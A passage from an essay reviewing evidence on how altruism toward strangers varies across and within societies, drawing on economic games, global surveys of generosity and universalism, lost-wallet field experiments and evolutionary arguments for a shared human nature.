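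These percentages are rough because the study covered few societies and the rankings were subjective. They also can't show whether markets make people fairer or fair-minded people find it easier to trade. If experience of markets directly changed a person's preferences, we would expect to see the effect within each society too, but the researchers mostly did not. In six of the societies, people who worked for wages offered no more than their neighbours, and Tsimane villages close to the market town offered no more than distant ones. Market integration may therefore work through norms that a whole community shares, or it may accompany some other difference between societies.

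### The second round

A second round of experiments kept five of the original populations and replaced the other ten. This time the stake in every game was one day's wage, and the procedures were more uniform. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, asked responders to decide in advance which offers they would refuse. This showed how each responder would treat a low offer, even if she received a generous one.

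In every population, refusals became more common as offers fell from half towards nothing, but the rates varied widely. In five populations, fewer than 15% of people would refuse an offer of 10%, while in four others more than 60% would. Refusals of excessive generosity also occurred outside New Guinea. People in six of the 14 non-student populations became more likely to refuse as offers rose above half.

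The researchers also let an uninvolved third person pay a fifth of her own money to punish a proposer. About 28% of Tsimane and Hadza participants would pay to punish someone who gave nothing, compared with more than 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. Populations that punished more also gave more in the dictator game. Willingness to punish was therefore widespread but varied greatly between societies, which is consistent with the conclusion of *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology* (Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, 2026).

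The market result held up in a later study. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Henrich and thirteen co-authors measured market integration by the percentage of a household's calories that it bought, instead of by subjective ranking. The percentage ranged from 0% among the Hadza to 100% in Accra and rural Missouri. Average dictator gifts ranged from 26% to 47% of the stake, and market integration accounted for 52% of the variation between populations. Christians and Muslims also tended to give more in the dictator and ultimatum games, but this link disappeared when the researchers controlled for differences between continents. Larger communities punished low offers more. The analysis did not include the payoffs to cooperation, so it did not test that part of the original explanation.

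These differences between averages can hide how much people in the same society differ. In the first round, a proposer's group accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers. In the second, about a third of the variation in the lowest offer people would accept was between populations, and the rest was within them. Some of the variation within groups is noise, because each person made only a few decisions. But the Zurich estimates show that people in the same place also differ in lasting ways.

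Differences within a single city can be as large as any in the project. In *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City*, Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill (2011) found that dictators in an affluent neighbourhood of Newcastle upon Tyne gave away close to half their money on average, while those in a deprived neighbourhood gave close to a tenth. National culture can't explain this gap, but people in the poorer neighbourhood may have cared less about the recipient, needed the money more or expected less from their neighbours.

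### How children learn to share

If societies teach people how to share, young children should differ less between societies than adults do. The psychologist Bailey House and his colleagues tested 326 children aged three to fourteen from six cultural groups, including urban Americans, Shuar farmers in Ecuador and villagers in Fiji. Children in all six groups shared at similar levels until about the age of seven (Jarrett, 2013, *Comparing children's sharing tendencies across diverse human societies*).

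House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, then studied eight societies to find out why generosity varies between them. Participants chose between a generous and a selfish way of dividing rewards. The researchers also showed people two videos, one calling the generous choice right and the other calling the selfish choice right, and asked which was more correct. According to Arizona State University's *Choose the generous reward* (2019), adults were more likely to be generous where most people in their community judged the generous video more correct.

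Neuroscience News reports in *New study on sharing shows social norms play a role* that children under seven mostly chose selfishly in all eight societies. From about age eight, their choices moved towards those of the adults around them, and so diverged between societies. At the same age, children in every society became more responsive to norms they had not met before, and this change followed a similar course in each. House and colleagues conclude that people everywhere develop the same readiness to learn norms, but behave differently because their norms differ.

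A defender of a shared utility function could build on this. Suppose everyone's utility from giving away a share g of some money is

U = (1 − g) − k(g − n)²

where n is the share that people around them consider right and k is the strength of their wish to comply. The best gift is then n − 1/(2k), provided this is not negative. With a k of 5, a person gives 40% where the norm is 50%, and 20% where the norm is 30%. Both people have the same function and live under different norms, much as Stigler and Becker would have it.

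People adapt quickly, which gives this idea some support. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025) presents evidence that even brief exposure to a new group's norms can change how children behave. It also cites a study of Hadza foragers, which found that camps continued to differ in how much their members contributed to a public good even as people moved between camps. This would be unlikely if each person had a fixed λ.

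But people who learn norms in the same way share a utility function only if n describes their surroundings rather than their own goals. Henrich and colleagues argue that people often internalise norms, so that treating strangers equally becomes a goal in itself. Two people who have internalised different norms want different things, even if they learned those norms in the same way. Everyone must also have the same k. House and colleagues show that responsiveness to norms develops along a similar path on average, but individuals could still differ greatly, and the variation within societies suggests that they do.

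### Do the games measure concern for others?

All of this evidence comes from people who knew that a researcher was involved, and some may have given money to please or impress them. In the villages, players often knew the researcher personally. Henrich and colleagues reply that this should have made players more generous, yet most groups offered less than students do. They also found no consistent relation between offers and the time the researcher had spent in the field. The researcher's presence is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between societies, although people might still have given less without a researcher there.

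Winking and Mizer (2013), in *Natural-Field Dictator Game Shows No Altruistic Giving*, tested giving among people who did not know they were in an experiment. One assistant stood near a bus stop in Las Vegas, talking on the phone. Another approached someone waiting there, said he was late for a ride to the airport, and handed over $20 in casino chips. Nobody gave any of the chips to the stranger on the phone. In laboratory dictator games, by contrast, almost two-thirds of the people given money share some of it.

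The neuroscientist Guido Biele objected, in a comment on Decision Science News, that the laboratory game explicitly introduces the second player, which makes it much clearer that the money is there to share. At the bus stop, the possible recipient was a passer-by with no obvious claim to the money. Stoop (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, also ran a dictator game with people who did not know they were taking part. He found a lot of prosocial behaviour, so being unaware of an experiment doesn't make everyone selfish.

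The Las Vegas result is also consistent with people giving the stranger's welfare some weight. As in any dictator game, someone with a λ below 1 and no particular concern about equality would have kept all the chips. The rules of the usual game suggest that a windfall ought to be divided, an idea that seems to have been missing at the bus stop. When the rules also allow dictators to take money from the other player, far fewer of them give any.

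The amount people give in these games is a poor measure of how much they care about others in general. Economists have often found that choices in such games poorly predict how much people help others outside the laboratory. This weakens any claim that the people of Lamalera are kinder than the Machiguenga, but it does much less to weaken the finding that communities have different rules about what people owe an anonymous partner.

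## What people around the world say they would give, and to whom

Experiments with real money are too expensive to run on a representative sample of the world's population. Surveys are much cheaper, so economists have used them to compare altruism between whole countries instead of between villages or groups of students. Most of the choices in these surveys are hypothetical, so their value as evidence depends on how well they predict what people actually do.

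### The Global Preference Survey

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) draws on answers from 80,000 people in 76 countries, which together hold about 90% of the world's population. The polling company Gallup interviewed them in 2012 as part of its yearly World Poll, typically about 1,000 per country.

Two of the questions measured altruism. In one, people imagined unexpectedly receiving 1,000 euros and said how much they would donate. In the other, they rated on an 11-point scale how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return. The researchers converted the 1,000 euros into local currency and scaled the sum to each country's median household income, so that it would be worth roughly as much to someone in Tanzania as to someone in Germany.

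The researchers chose these questions by experiment. Participants in Germany made choices with real money and answered many differently worded survey questions. The researchers kept the combination of questions that best predicted the real choices. For altruism, the hypothetical donation received a weight of 63.5% and the self-rating 36.5%. Gallup also tested the survey in 22 countries to check that people understood it. But even if people in another country understand a question, it may predict their behaviour less well than it predicted Germans' behaviour.

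People with higher altruism scores were also more likely to report giving and helping. Someone who scored one standard deviation higher than a compatriot (the difference between an average person and one who scores above about 84% of people) was 6.6 percentage points more likely to report having donated money and 5.6 points more likely to report having helped a stranger. Overall, 31.8% of people reported donating and 48.3% reported helping a stranger. The link with donating was statistically significant in 80% of the countries. However, both the scores and the behaviour are self-reported, so anyone who exaggerates their generosity could do so in both.

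The donation question also doesn't specify what the money would achieve. Two people with the same λ will give different amounts if one trusts charities and the other expects officials to steal the money. A low score can therefore reflect distrust of charities as well as a lack of concern for others.

### More variation within countries than between them

Average altruism was highest in the group made up of the United States, Canada and Australia, and lowest in Eastern Europe. The most and least altruistic countries were at least one standard deviation apart, and the difference was statistically significant for 80% of country pairs. Even a significant difference can be small, because with about 1,000 people in each country, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation is enough.

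Differences between countries accounted for only 12.3% of the total variation in altruism. For example, suppose two countries have four people each, and everyone is asked how much of 1,000 euros they would donate. People in the first country answer 20, 60, 140 and 180 euros, and people in the second answer 70, 110, 190 and 230. The second country's average is 150 euros, 50% higher than the first country's average of 100. Yet the person in the first country who would give 180 euros is more generous than half the people in the second.

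Statisticians measure variation by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the example, each country's average is 25 away from the overall average of 125, so the variance between countries is 25², or 625. Individuals are 40 or 80 away from their own country's average, so the variance within countries is 4,000. Differences between countries therefore account for 625 of the total variance of 4,625, or about 14%, which is close to the real figure for altruism. It is also close to the figure for ultimatum offers in the first round of experiments in small-scale societies, where differences between groups accounted for 12% of the variation.

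Careless answers exaggerate the variation within countries, because individual errors largely cancel out in a national average. Falk and colleagues correct for this using the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions. If that correlation were only 0.33, which they consider very pessimistic, about two-thirds of the variation in the scores would be noise, and the true share of variation between countries would be 12.3% divided by 0.33, or about 37%. Correlations for single questions of this kind are typically between 0.5 and 0.6, which would put the share at 21% to 25%. Even on the pessimistic assumption, most of the variation is between people in the same country.

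Country, sex, age and self-rated skill at mathematics together explained only about 13% of the variation. Using provinces or states instead of countries raised the figure to 19%, but part of that rise is automatic, because dividing people into more groups always fits the data better. Women scored a tenth of a standard deviation higher than men, and age made no significant difference.

This is a problem for the idea that everyone has the same wish to comply with norms but lives under different ones. National norms could explain at most the differences between countries. Norms that vary between towns or families could explain more, and the provincial figure suggests that local conditions matter somewhat. A defender of the idea could also point out that the windfall was scaled to each country's median income but not to each person's, so 1,000 euros would be a large sum to some respondents and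 a small one to others in the same city.

### A thousand dollars for a friend and a stranger

People may also disagree about whose welfare should count. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) surveyed about 64,000 people in 60 countries on this question, mostly by telephone, between September 2020 and February 2021. Respondents imagined earning $1,000, or a comparable sum in their own currency, and having to divide all of it between two people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from the respondent's country. The other came from one of the respondent's own groups, or in-groups, and was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background.

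Each respondent answered for two of these five people, picked at random. Everyone then divided another $1,000 between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world. The researchers' measure of universalism is the average share given to the more distant person, so someone who always splits the money equally scores 50%.

Nobody could keep any of the money, so the answers show only how much weight people put on one recipient relative to the other. Cappelen and his co-authors make this precise by assuming that a recipient's benefit grows with the logarithm of the money, which means that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The best share for a friend is then

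friend's share = λ_friend / (λ_friend + λ_stranger)

Three invented people show what this does and doesn't measure.

| Person | λ for a friend | λ for a stranger | Friend receives | Stranger receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.6 | 0.3 | $667 | $333 |
| Tom | 0.06 | 0.03 | $667 | $333 |
| Lee | 0.05 | 0.05 | $500 | $500 |

Maria and Tom give the same answer, although Maria cares ten times as much about both recipients. Lee is the only universalist, but would pay at most 5 cents to benefit a stranger by a dollar, while Maria would pay up to 30 cents. A population of universalists could therefore be less generous to strangers than a population that favours its friends.

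On average, respondents gave 37% to the more distant person. About 26% of respondents split the money equally every time, while 17% gave the more distant person a fifth or less, and 6% always gave everything to the in-group member. National averages ranged from around 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. Differences between countries accounted for 8.4% of the variation, even less than for altruism. Cappelen and colleagues warn that careless answers inflate the variation within countries here too.

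If the formula is right, a person who gives the stranger a fifth weights the in-group member four times as heavily as the stranger. One in six respondents therefore favored the in-group member at least this much, and one in four weighted the two equally. These answers are strong evidence against the same-form reading.

People also disagree about the kind of rule to follow, as well as the size of the weights. Someone who favours a friend follows an agent-relative rule, because the right division depends on whose friend the recipient is. Someone who always splits equally would accept the same division whoever was making it, so their rule is agent-neutral in Parfit's terms, at least for this choice.

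The true share of universalists is probably below 26%. Each respondent answered for only two of the five in-group members, so about 60% never had to choose between a relative and a stranger, and respondents favoured relatives most. Some people may also split equally because they dislike treating two people differently, even though they care slightly more about one of them.

In 55 of the 60 countries, people favoured family most, and in 42 they favoured friends second most. They showed much less favouritism towards someone who shared only their religion or ethnic background. The same-ingredients reading predicts this kind of shared pattern.

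### Why people favour their own

Most people who favour their own side seem to believe that they ought to. Cappelen and his co-authors asked half of the respondents how they would divide the money, and the other half how they would divide it if they did what they thought was morally right. The average share for the in-group was only 0.6 percentage points lower among those asked the moral question. This seems to weaken one possible defence of shared values, that people who favour their friends are falling short of a standard they accept.

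People might also favour friends because they think their friends are better people. Some of those who answered the moral version were told to assume that both recipients were equally good. This made no statistically detectable difference, so different beliefs about who deserves the money probably explain little. The survey does less to rule out self-interest, because a friend who receives $667 may return the favour one day, while a random stranger almost certainly won't.

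Cappelen and colleagues explain the differences between countries mainly through history. Countries are less universalist today if their people traditionally worked and traded within large, tightly knit families, where loyalty to relatives was useful. So are countries with a history of large irrigation systems, which neighbours had to build and maintain together. Both findings are correlations between national averages, and countries with different farming and family histories also differ in many other ways.

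The evidence on democracy is somewhat stronger, because it comes from comparisons within countries. People who had lived more of their lives under democracy were more universalist, after accounting for age and country. Among migrants in the same country, those from more democratic countries were also more universalist.

Even this result depends on how Cappelen and his co-authors handled what seem to be recording errors. In 11% of the decisions, the respondent gave less to the in-group member than to the stranger. These respondents should have been especially likely to report helping strangers, but the more they gave the stranger, the less likely they were to report such help. The researchers concluded that many of these answers had been recorded in reverse, and they switched the answers of 6.8% of respondents. Most of their findings hold with the original answers, but the effect of experience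 with democracy is no longer statistically significant.

Other common explanations did not fit the data well. Before seeing the data, the researchers predicted that graduates and people in cities would be more universalist, as earlier Western studies had found. That was true in rich Western countries, but in poorer countries both groups were less universalist than their compatriots. Richer countries were also slightly less universalist than poorer ones. This is consistent with the finding that dictators gave more to anonymous partners where people bought more of their food, because people can give strangers a lot and still give their friends more.

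Hypothetical answers may be less of a problem here than in the donation question, because even with real money respondents would not have been giving up anything of their own. They therefore had less reason to exaggerate what they would give. Earlier tests in the United States found that people's answers closely matched their choices with real money, and that universalists gave less to local organisations and more to national and international ones. A meta-analysis cited by Cappelen and colleagues found that people favoured their own group equally strongly whether the stakes in cooperation experiments were real or hypothetical. Respondents may still have wanted to appear fair to the interviewer, perhaps more so in some countries than in others.

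### What people report having done

Gallup also asks about actual behaviour. Each year, its interviewers ask people whether they have donated money to a charity, volunteered their time or helped a stranger in the past month. The World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing* (2025) gives these global averages:

| In the past month | 2017–2019 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated money | 28% | 34.6% | 31.7% |
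| Volunteered | 20% | 24.2% | 22.9% |
| Helped a stranger | 50% | 61.4% | 58.8% |
| Did at least one of these | 63% | 73.1% | 70.0% |

According to Gallup's own figures in *Global Generosity*, 33% of people in 2024 said they had donated, 26% said they had volunteered and 56% said they had helped a stranger. Reported helping fell from 2023 to 2024 in both sets of figures.

A change in method may explain part of the rise since 2019, but it can't explain all of it. Gallup switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews in some regions in 2020 (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026, *International evidence on happiness and social media*), and people may describe themselves differently on the phone. But the rise was especially large in Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, where Gallup had used the telephone all along.

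These figures make it hard to believe that most people have no concern for strangers. We can learn much less from them about how strong that concern is, because helping a stranger can be as easy as giving directions. Someone who hasn't helped a stranger in the past month may also not have met one who needed help.

Circumstances can also change these figures faster than people's values are likely to change. In Ethiopia, the share of people who had helped a stranger fell from 66% in 2023 to 44% in 2024, according to Gallup figures quoted by Baptist News Global. Gallup links the fall to conflict, drought, natural disasters and high living costs. It is more likely that Ethiopians had less to spare, or fewer chances to help, than that they came to care less about strangers.

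In these rankings of 147 countries for 2022–2024, countries near the top for one act are often not near the top for all three. This suggests that each country doesn't have a single level of altruism.

| Country | Donating | Volunteering | Helping a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 1 | 1 | 59 |
| Kenya | 24 | 3 | 4 |
| Netherlands | 9 | 42 | 134 |
| Finland | 39 | 75 | 96 |
| Jamaica | 108 | 9 | 1 |
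| Japan | 131 | 104 | 147 |
| Egypt | 143 | 147 | 38 |

The World Happiness Report explains many of these contrasts by differences in opportunity. Finland's public services leave fewer people in need of a stranger's help, yet Finns are among the most confident that a stranger would return a lost wallet. In Jamaica, Liberia and Sierra Leone, where charities are fewer and less reliable, people often help strangers but seldom donate. Religious customs also matter. Gallup attributes Indonesia's 89% donation rate partly to religious obligations, although only 3% of people in Morocco, another mostly Muslim country, reported donating.

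These explanations follow the approach of Stigler and Becker, and they fit the differences between countries fairly well. They are less convincing for differences between two people in the same town with the same charities, the same public services and similar chances to meet someone in need.

### Asking the question in another way

A small change in a survey question's wording can make a country look much more generous. The Gallup question counts only donations to charities in the past month. The Charities Aid Foundation's *World Giving Report reveals factors that increase generosity to good causes* (2026) also counts religious giving and money given directly to people in need, and covers a whole year. By this measure, 61% of people in 105 countries gave something in 2025, and the average gift was 1% of income.

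The change also affects which regions look generous. On the foundation's measure, people in Africa gave 1.6% of their income and people in Europe 0.6%. Several of the highest scores in the survey of universalism also came from sub-Saharan Africa. But the region scored below the world average for altruism in the Global Preference Survey, and donating to charity is the least common of Gallup's three acts there. These results need not conflict, because people who give mainly to relatives and neighbours in need could report giving a large part of their income and still say they would donate little of a windfall to a good cause.

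Different survey questions about altruism can also give different results. In the World Values Survey, another large international survey, people say whether they resemble someone who thinks it important to do something for the good of society. Falk and colleagues compared the national averages with their own altruism scores in 35 countries and found a correlation of only 0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance. They suggest that the World Values Survey question may be about society rather than individual generosity. That is plausible, but the choice of survey could still greatly change which countries appear most altruistic.

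Another difficulty with self-ratings is that people tend to judge themselves against those around them. A woman who gives a tenth of her income may call herself generous in a town where most people give nothing, but selfish in a town where most give a fifth. The World Happiness Report suggests that such comparisons may help explain why earlier research found that people in more collectivist countries, where ties to family and community are stronger, describe themselves as more empathetic but seem to help strangers less. Respondents there may also be thinking of people they know when they answer questions about empathy.

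These problems make it unwise to rank countries by how much their people care about others. They cast less doubt on the finding that people in the same country differ from one another, because people in one country usually answer the same question in the same language and with similar institutions in mind. They may still understand the question differently, but this is unlikely to explain most of the variation between them.

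## Lost wallets in forty countries

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, handed in lost wallets in 40 countries and counted how many recipients tried to reach the owner. The recipients could keep something of value and had no reason to suspect an experiment. The wallets were therefore a better test than promises to donate an imaginary windfall, which cost nothing, or laboratory games, whose players know that a researcher will see what they do.

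### What happened at the counter

The researchers handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities, usually about 400 per country. An assistant took each wallet to the counter of a bank, a hotel, a post office, a museum or other cultural venue, or a public office such as a police station. The assistant told an employee that the wallet had been lying in the street around the corner, asked the employee to take care of it, and hurried off without leaving a name.

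Each wallet was a transparent card case, so the employee could see the contents without opening it. It held a key, a grocery list in the local language and three business cards with a man's name and email address. Some wallets, chosen at random, also held the equivalent of US$13.45 in local currency, adjusted for local prices.

A wallet counted as reported if someone wrote to its email address within 100 days. An employee who put a wallet in a drawer and waited for the owner to come in therefore counted the same as one who took the money.

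### More money, more reports

Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries, and in the other two the difference was not statistically significant. The increase was about as large in countries where few employees reported wallets without money as in countries where many did.

In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also handed in wallets containing $94.15, since $13.45 might be too little to tempt anyone. Across the three countries, employees reported 46% of the wallets with no money, 61% of those with $13.45 and 72% of those with $94.15.

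Cohn and colleagues looked for selfish explanations and found little support for them. If employees had feared punishment, the money in the wallet should have made more difference where there were security cameras, other people nearby or stricter laws on lost property, but it did not. When the researchers collected a sample of the reported wallets, more than 98% of the money was still there, so employees were not reporting wallets and keeping the cash. In surveys in the same three countries, people did not expect a bigger reward for returning a wallet with more money in it.

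### Concern for the owner and theft aversion

In the researchers' own explanation, four things matter to the finder: the gain from keeping the wallet, the effort of contacting the owner, concern for the owner, and *theft aversion*, which is a dislike of seeing oneself as a thief. In a simplified version of their model, a finder reports the wallet if

λ(k + m) + tm > m + e

where m is the money in the wallet, k is what the key is worth to the owner, λ is the weight the finder puts on the owner's welfare, t is the finder's theft aversion per dollar kept, and e is the effort of getting in touch.

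Each extra dollar adds λ + t to the left side and 1 to the right, so adding money makes reporting more attractive only if λ + t is greater than 1. Without theft aversion, anyone with a λ below 1 has less reason to report a wallet the more money it contains.

Suppose the key is worth $40 to the owner, and contacting the owner is as unpleasant for the finder as losing $5. Three invented finders would then behave as follows.

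| Finder | λ | t | No money | $13.45 | $94.15 | $13.45 but no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 0.2 | 0 | Reports | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Oscar | 0 | 1.5 | Does not report | Reports | Reports | Reports |
| Ruth | 0.1 | 1 | Does not report | Reports | Reports | Keeps |

Nadia cares most about the owner but keeps every wallet with money in it, while Oscar doesn't care about the owner and reports all of them. Someone who returns a full wallet may therefore be honest without being altruistic, so return rates are a poor measure of λ.

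The key lets us separate the two motives because it is valuable to the owner but worthless to the finder. Leaving it out should matter to people who care about the owner, such as Ruth, but not to Oscar. In the same three countries, Cohn and colleagues handed in some wallets that contained $13.45 but no key. Leaving out the key lowered the reporting rate by 9.2 percentage points, so at least some employees acted partly out of concern for a stranger.

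The evidence for theft aversion is less direct. The researchers asked people in national surveys to imagine receiving one of the wallets and to rate, from 0 to 10, how much failing to return it would feel like stealing. Ratings rose with the amount of money, but the key made no reliable difference. This fits the model, but people's answers about an imagined wallet may not reflect the motives of the employees who received a real one.

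Concern for the owner could also explain more of the effect of money than the model allows. The model assumes that employees who don't report a wallet take what is in it. If an employee would never take the money, and would otherwise leave the wallet in a drawer, then the money is no temptation and the condition for reporting becomes λ(k + m) > e. Someone with a λ of 0.1 and no theft aversion would then ignore the empty wallet, since 4 is less than 5, but report the one with $13.45, since 5.3 is more than 5. The World Happiness Report favours this kind of explanation, describing the higher return rate for wallets with money as a likely example of people being more willing to help when the benefit is clear.

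### What people expected

Most people did not expect the result. Cohn and colleagues asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to predict the reporting rates in the United States, and promised the first group a cash bonus for the most accurate answers.

| Money in the wallet | Public's average prediction | Economists' average prediction | Actual rate, US, UK and Poland combined |
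|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 69% | 46% |
| $13.45 | 65% | 69% | 61% |
| $94.15 | 55% | 66% | 72% |

Among the public, 64% expected the rate to fall as the money increased and only 18% expected it to rise. The economists did somewhat better, with 49% expecting a fall and 29% a rise. Answers to further questions suggested that the public expected selfishness to grow with the sum at stake and gave little thought to how it would feel to be a thief.

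The World Happiness Report compares the return rates in the 40 countries with a 2019 poll that asked people how likely a stranger would be to return their lost wallet. The actual rate was 1.8 times the expected one. The gap was even wider in Toronto, where people expected 23% of lost wallets to come back, but more than 80% did when researchers dropped some as a test. People did have some idea of how countries differ, since the correlation between expected and actual returns across the 40 countries was 0.62.

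The authors conclude that people are far too pessimistic about the kindness of others. That is probably right for wallets lost in the street, but the figure of 1.8 comes from comparing two different situations. Poll respondents predicted what a stranger who found a wallet would do, whereas people in the experiment were given a wallet that someone had apparently already found and handed in. These people were also at work, often in jobs where dealing with lost property is normal. Americans were probably much too optimistic about empty wallets, for which they predicted 73%, and their clearest mistake was about the effect of money.

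### The dispute over China

Countries differed far more in how many wallets people reported than in how they responded to money. Average reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76%. Switzerland and Norway had the highest rates and China had the lowest, according to Nairobi News' *People likelier to return wallets with more cash, new study shows*. Differences in national wealth explain only part of this variation. Rates were also higher in countries with better education, more inclusive political institutions and moral values that extend beyond the in-group, but these are correlations between countries and may have other causes.

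China's position attracted a lot of attention, although the South China Morning Post's *Are people in China less honest than Americans and Europeans?* points out that the study was not meant to rank countries. One objection was that the researchers had counted only emails, which many people in China seldom use.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in ten Chinese cities, then went back to ask for the wallets. Employees had emailed only 27.4% of the owners, but the researchers recovered 77.8% of the wallets, according to the state newspaper China Daily (Yan, 2023). Yang and colleagues describe the email rate as similar to the original study's, although it is nearly twice the 14% average that study found in China. They argue that people in collectivist cultures tend to keep a lost wallet safe for its owner, while people in individualist cultures tend to contact the owner.

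The recovery rate is good evidence that most of the employees who sent no email had not stolen the wallet. It doesn't show where China would rank, because nobody went back for the unreported wallets in the other 39 countries, where many employees may also have been keeping them safe.

*Additional Details for “A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures”* (2023), a reply by members of the original team, argues that the evidence about collectivism came from a statistical error. Yang and colleagues had measured collectivism by the share of a province's farmland used for rice, on the theory that growing rice makes neighbours depend on one another. Their regression also gave each city its own baseline. If more wallets are returned in Guangzhou than in Beijing, the two baselines absorb the whole difference, leaving none for rice farming to explain.

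The estimate then depends on an arbitrary choice of reference city. Each extra percentage point of rice land seemed to raise the recovery rate by 0.46 points with Beijing as the reference, but to lower it by 1.99 points with Shanghai. When the original researchers removed the city baselines, the estimate fell to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant. None of the 4,400 versions of the analysis they tried produced a significant link.

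In *Reply to Tannenbaum et al* (2023), Zhang, Sun and other members of the Chinese team answered that they had measured collectivism by province, not by city, so collectivism and city could not overlap completely. They added that a small study could easily miss a real link. The first answer fails because, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024), a figure for a whole province is still the same for everyone in a given city. The second answer is fair, but it also means that the study was too small to support the team's strong cultural conclusion.

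The original authors had a weaker case for using emails to measure honesty. They found that money was missing from 13% of the recovered wallets whose recipients had not emailed, compared with 5% where they had. That suggests emailing is the better sign of honesty, though the difference could be due to chance. But 87% of the employees who had not emailed about these recovered wallets had still left the money alone. The original authors conceded, in a passage quoted in NetEase's *中国人诚信度排名垫底?* (2023), that using only one measure "may limit generalizability".

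Many people in China thought that keeping a lost wallet safe was not enough. In a national survey by Yang and colleagues, 62% of respondents said that failing to contact the owner was dishonest. The figure was 39% among employees in the experiment, but they were asked after learning that they had been part of a study, and more than a quarter did not answer.

The Chinese replication reproduced one part of the original finding, that employees were more likely to email the owner when the wallet contained money.

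### Making contact easier

In *Randomized studies in China*, Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) handed in 660 wallets in Beijing and Shanghai, each with a key and no money. They replaced the email address with a QR code on a sticker, which opened a page in WeChat, the country's main messaging app, with a button for phoning the owner. The call rate was 59.3%, whereas employees in China had reported only 7% of the moneyless wallets in the original experiment.

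The researchers warn against comparing these figures directly. They used other kinds of institution, including pharmacies, and did not test an email address alongside the QR code. Still, the gap is so large that the means of contact probably matters a lot. In the simplified model, it changes only the effort e. If e falls from 5 to 3, Ruth reports even the empty wallet, although she cares no more about the owner and is no more averse to theft. Stigler and Becker would expect at least some national differences to have this sort of cause.

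People's beliefs about the wallet matter too. Hung and colleagues asked 1,052 people in Chinese cities to imagine receiving one, and respondents were more suspicious of a scam if it was empty than if it held a large sum. Some said online that an owner might turn up and accuse the finder of taking money that had never been there. In the field experiment, 63.4% of employees phoned when the sticker had no special message, but only 47.3% did when it assured them that the wallet was not a scam, perhaps because the assurance made them think of scams.

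This offers another explanation for the effect of money, at least in China. An employee may report a wallet with money in it more readily because it looks like a real loss. Hung and colleagues did not test whether people elsewhere are equally suspicious of empty wallets, so it is unclear how much of the worldwide pattern this could explain.

### A shared average

People responded to the money in the same way in nearly every country, which is some of the best evidence that people are alike in how they treat strangers. This evidence comes from observed behaviour, whereas Gallup's counts of helpful acts rely on people's own reports. The pattern held in places with very different incomes and institutions, and it contradicted what most people predicted.

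However, these countries share an average response, and individuals may respond quite differently. Each employee received only one wallet, so nobody knows what the same person would have done with another. Perhaps 40% of employees would report any wallet, 11% would report it only if it held money, and 49% would never report one. Or perhaps 20% would report any wallet, 20% only if it held no money, 31% only if it held money, and 29% would never report one. Both populations would produce the observed rates of 40% without money and 51% with it, but the second contains many people like Nadia, who respond to money in the opposite way from the average.

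The employees also differed within every country. In the country with the highest average, employees did not report about a quarter of the wallets, and in China some employees wrote to the owner even when the wallet was empty. If the 40 national rates were spread evenly between 14% and 76%, differences between countries would account for about 13% of the total variation, close to the share Falk and colleagues found for altruism. Much of the rest could be chance, since an honest receptionist may forget a wallet on a busy morning.

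The results count against a simple version of the same-ingredients reading, in which people weigh only their own gain against the welfare of others. Employees must also have cared about what kind of person they were, unless the money never tempted them or they trusted full wallets more than empty ones. Van Leeuwen and Alger found a similar motive, the Kantian one, in every type of laboratory player. Theft aversion may be just as widespread, but the experiment can't show whether everyone has it. Even when the wallets held $94.15, 28% went unreported, and some of the employees who received them may have felt no reluctance to keep the money.

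## One human nature, tested on psychopathy and on people who give a kidney to a stranger

Experiments with money and lost wallets show that people differ in how they treat strangers, but can't show whether anyone lacks concern for others altogether. Evolutionary psychologists expect that almost nobody does, because in their theory all humans share the same complex mental machinery and differ mainly in how it is set. People with psychopathy and people who give a kidney to a stranger seem to be at opposite extremes of altruism, so they are a hard test of this idea.

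### Why complex machinery is nearly universal

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, define an adaptation as a feature that became established because it helped the individuals who had it, or their relatives, to reproduce. Complex adaptations have many parts that must work together, and building them takes hundreds or thousands of genes. Each child receives a random half of each parent's genes, so if people carried different genes for the essential parts, their children would inherit mismatched sets and the adaptation would fail. A complex adaptation can therefore work reliably only if nearly everyone carries all the genes for it.

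In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, points out that if an adaptation needs six genes and each is independently present in 10% of people, only one person in a million has all six. Even if 99% of people had each gene, only 37% would have the full set for an adaptation that needed 100.

Such machinery also has to evolve one gene at a time. Suppose gene B is useful only to people who have gene A. If 20% of people have A, B brings only a fifth of its full benefit on average. Yudkowsky concludes that A must become nearly universal before selection strongly favours B. One reader objected in the comments that B could still spread when only 20% of people have A, provided it did no harm without A. That is true, but A becomes more useful as B spreads, so both genes would still tend to become nearly universal.

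Simple differences of degree can persist because they don't stop the parts from working together. Human stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity but share a basic design. Similarly, Tooby and Cosmides suggest, everyone may have the same mechanism for aggression while some people have a "shorter fuse". They think many such differences are a side effect of defences against disease. Parasites adapt to the most common proteins in a population, so people with rare proteins are harder to infect. This keeps many variants of each protein in circulation, and some of them slightly alter the brain.

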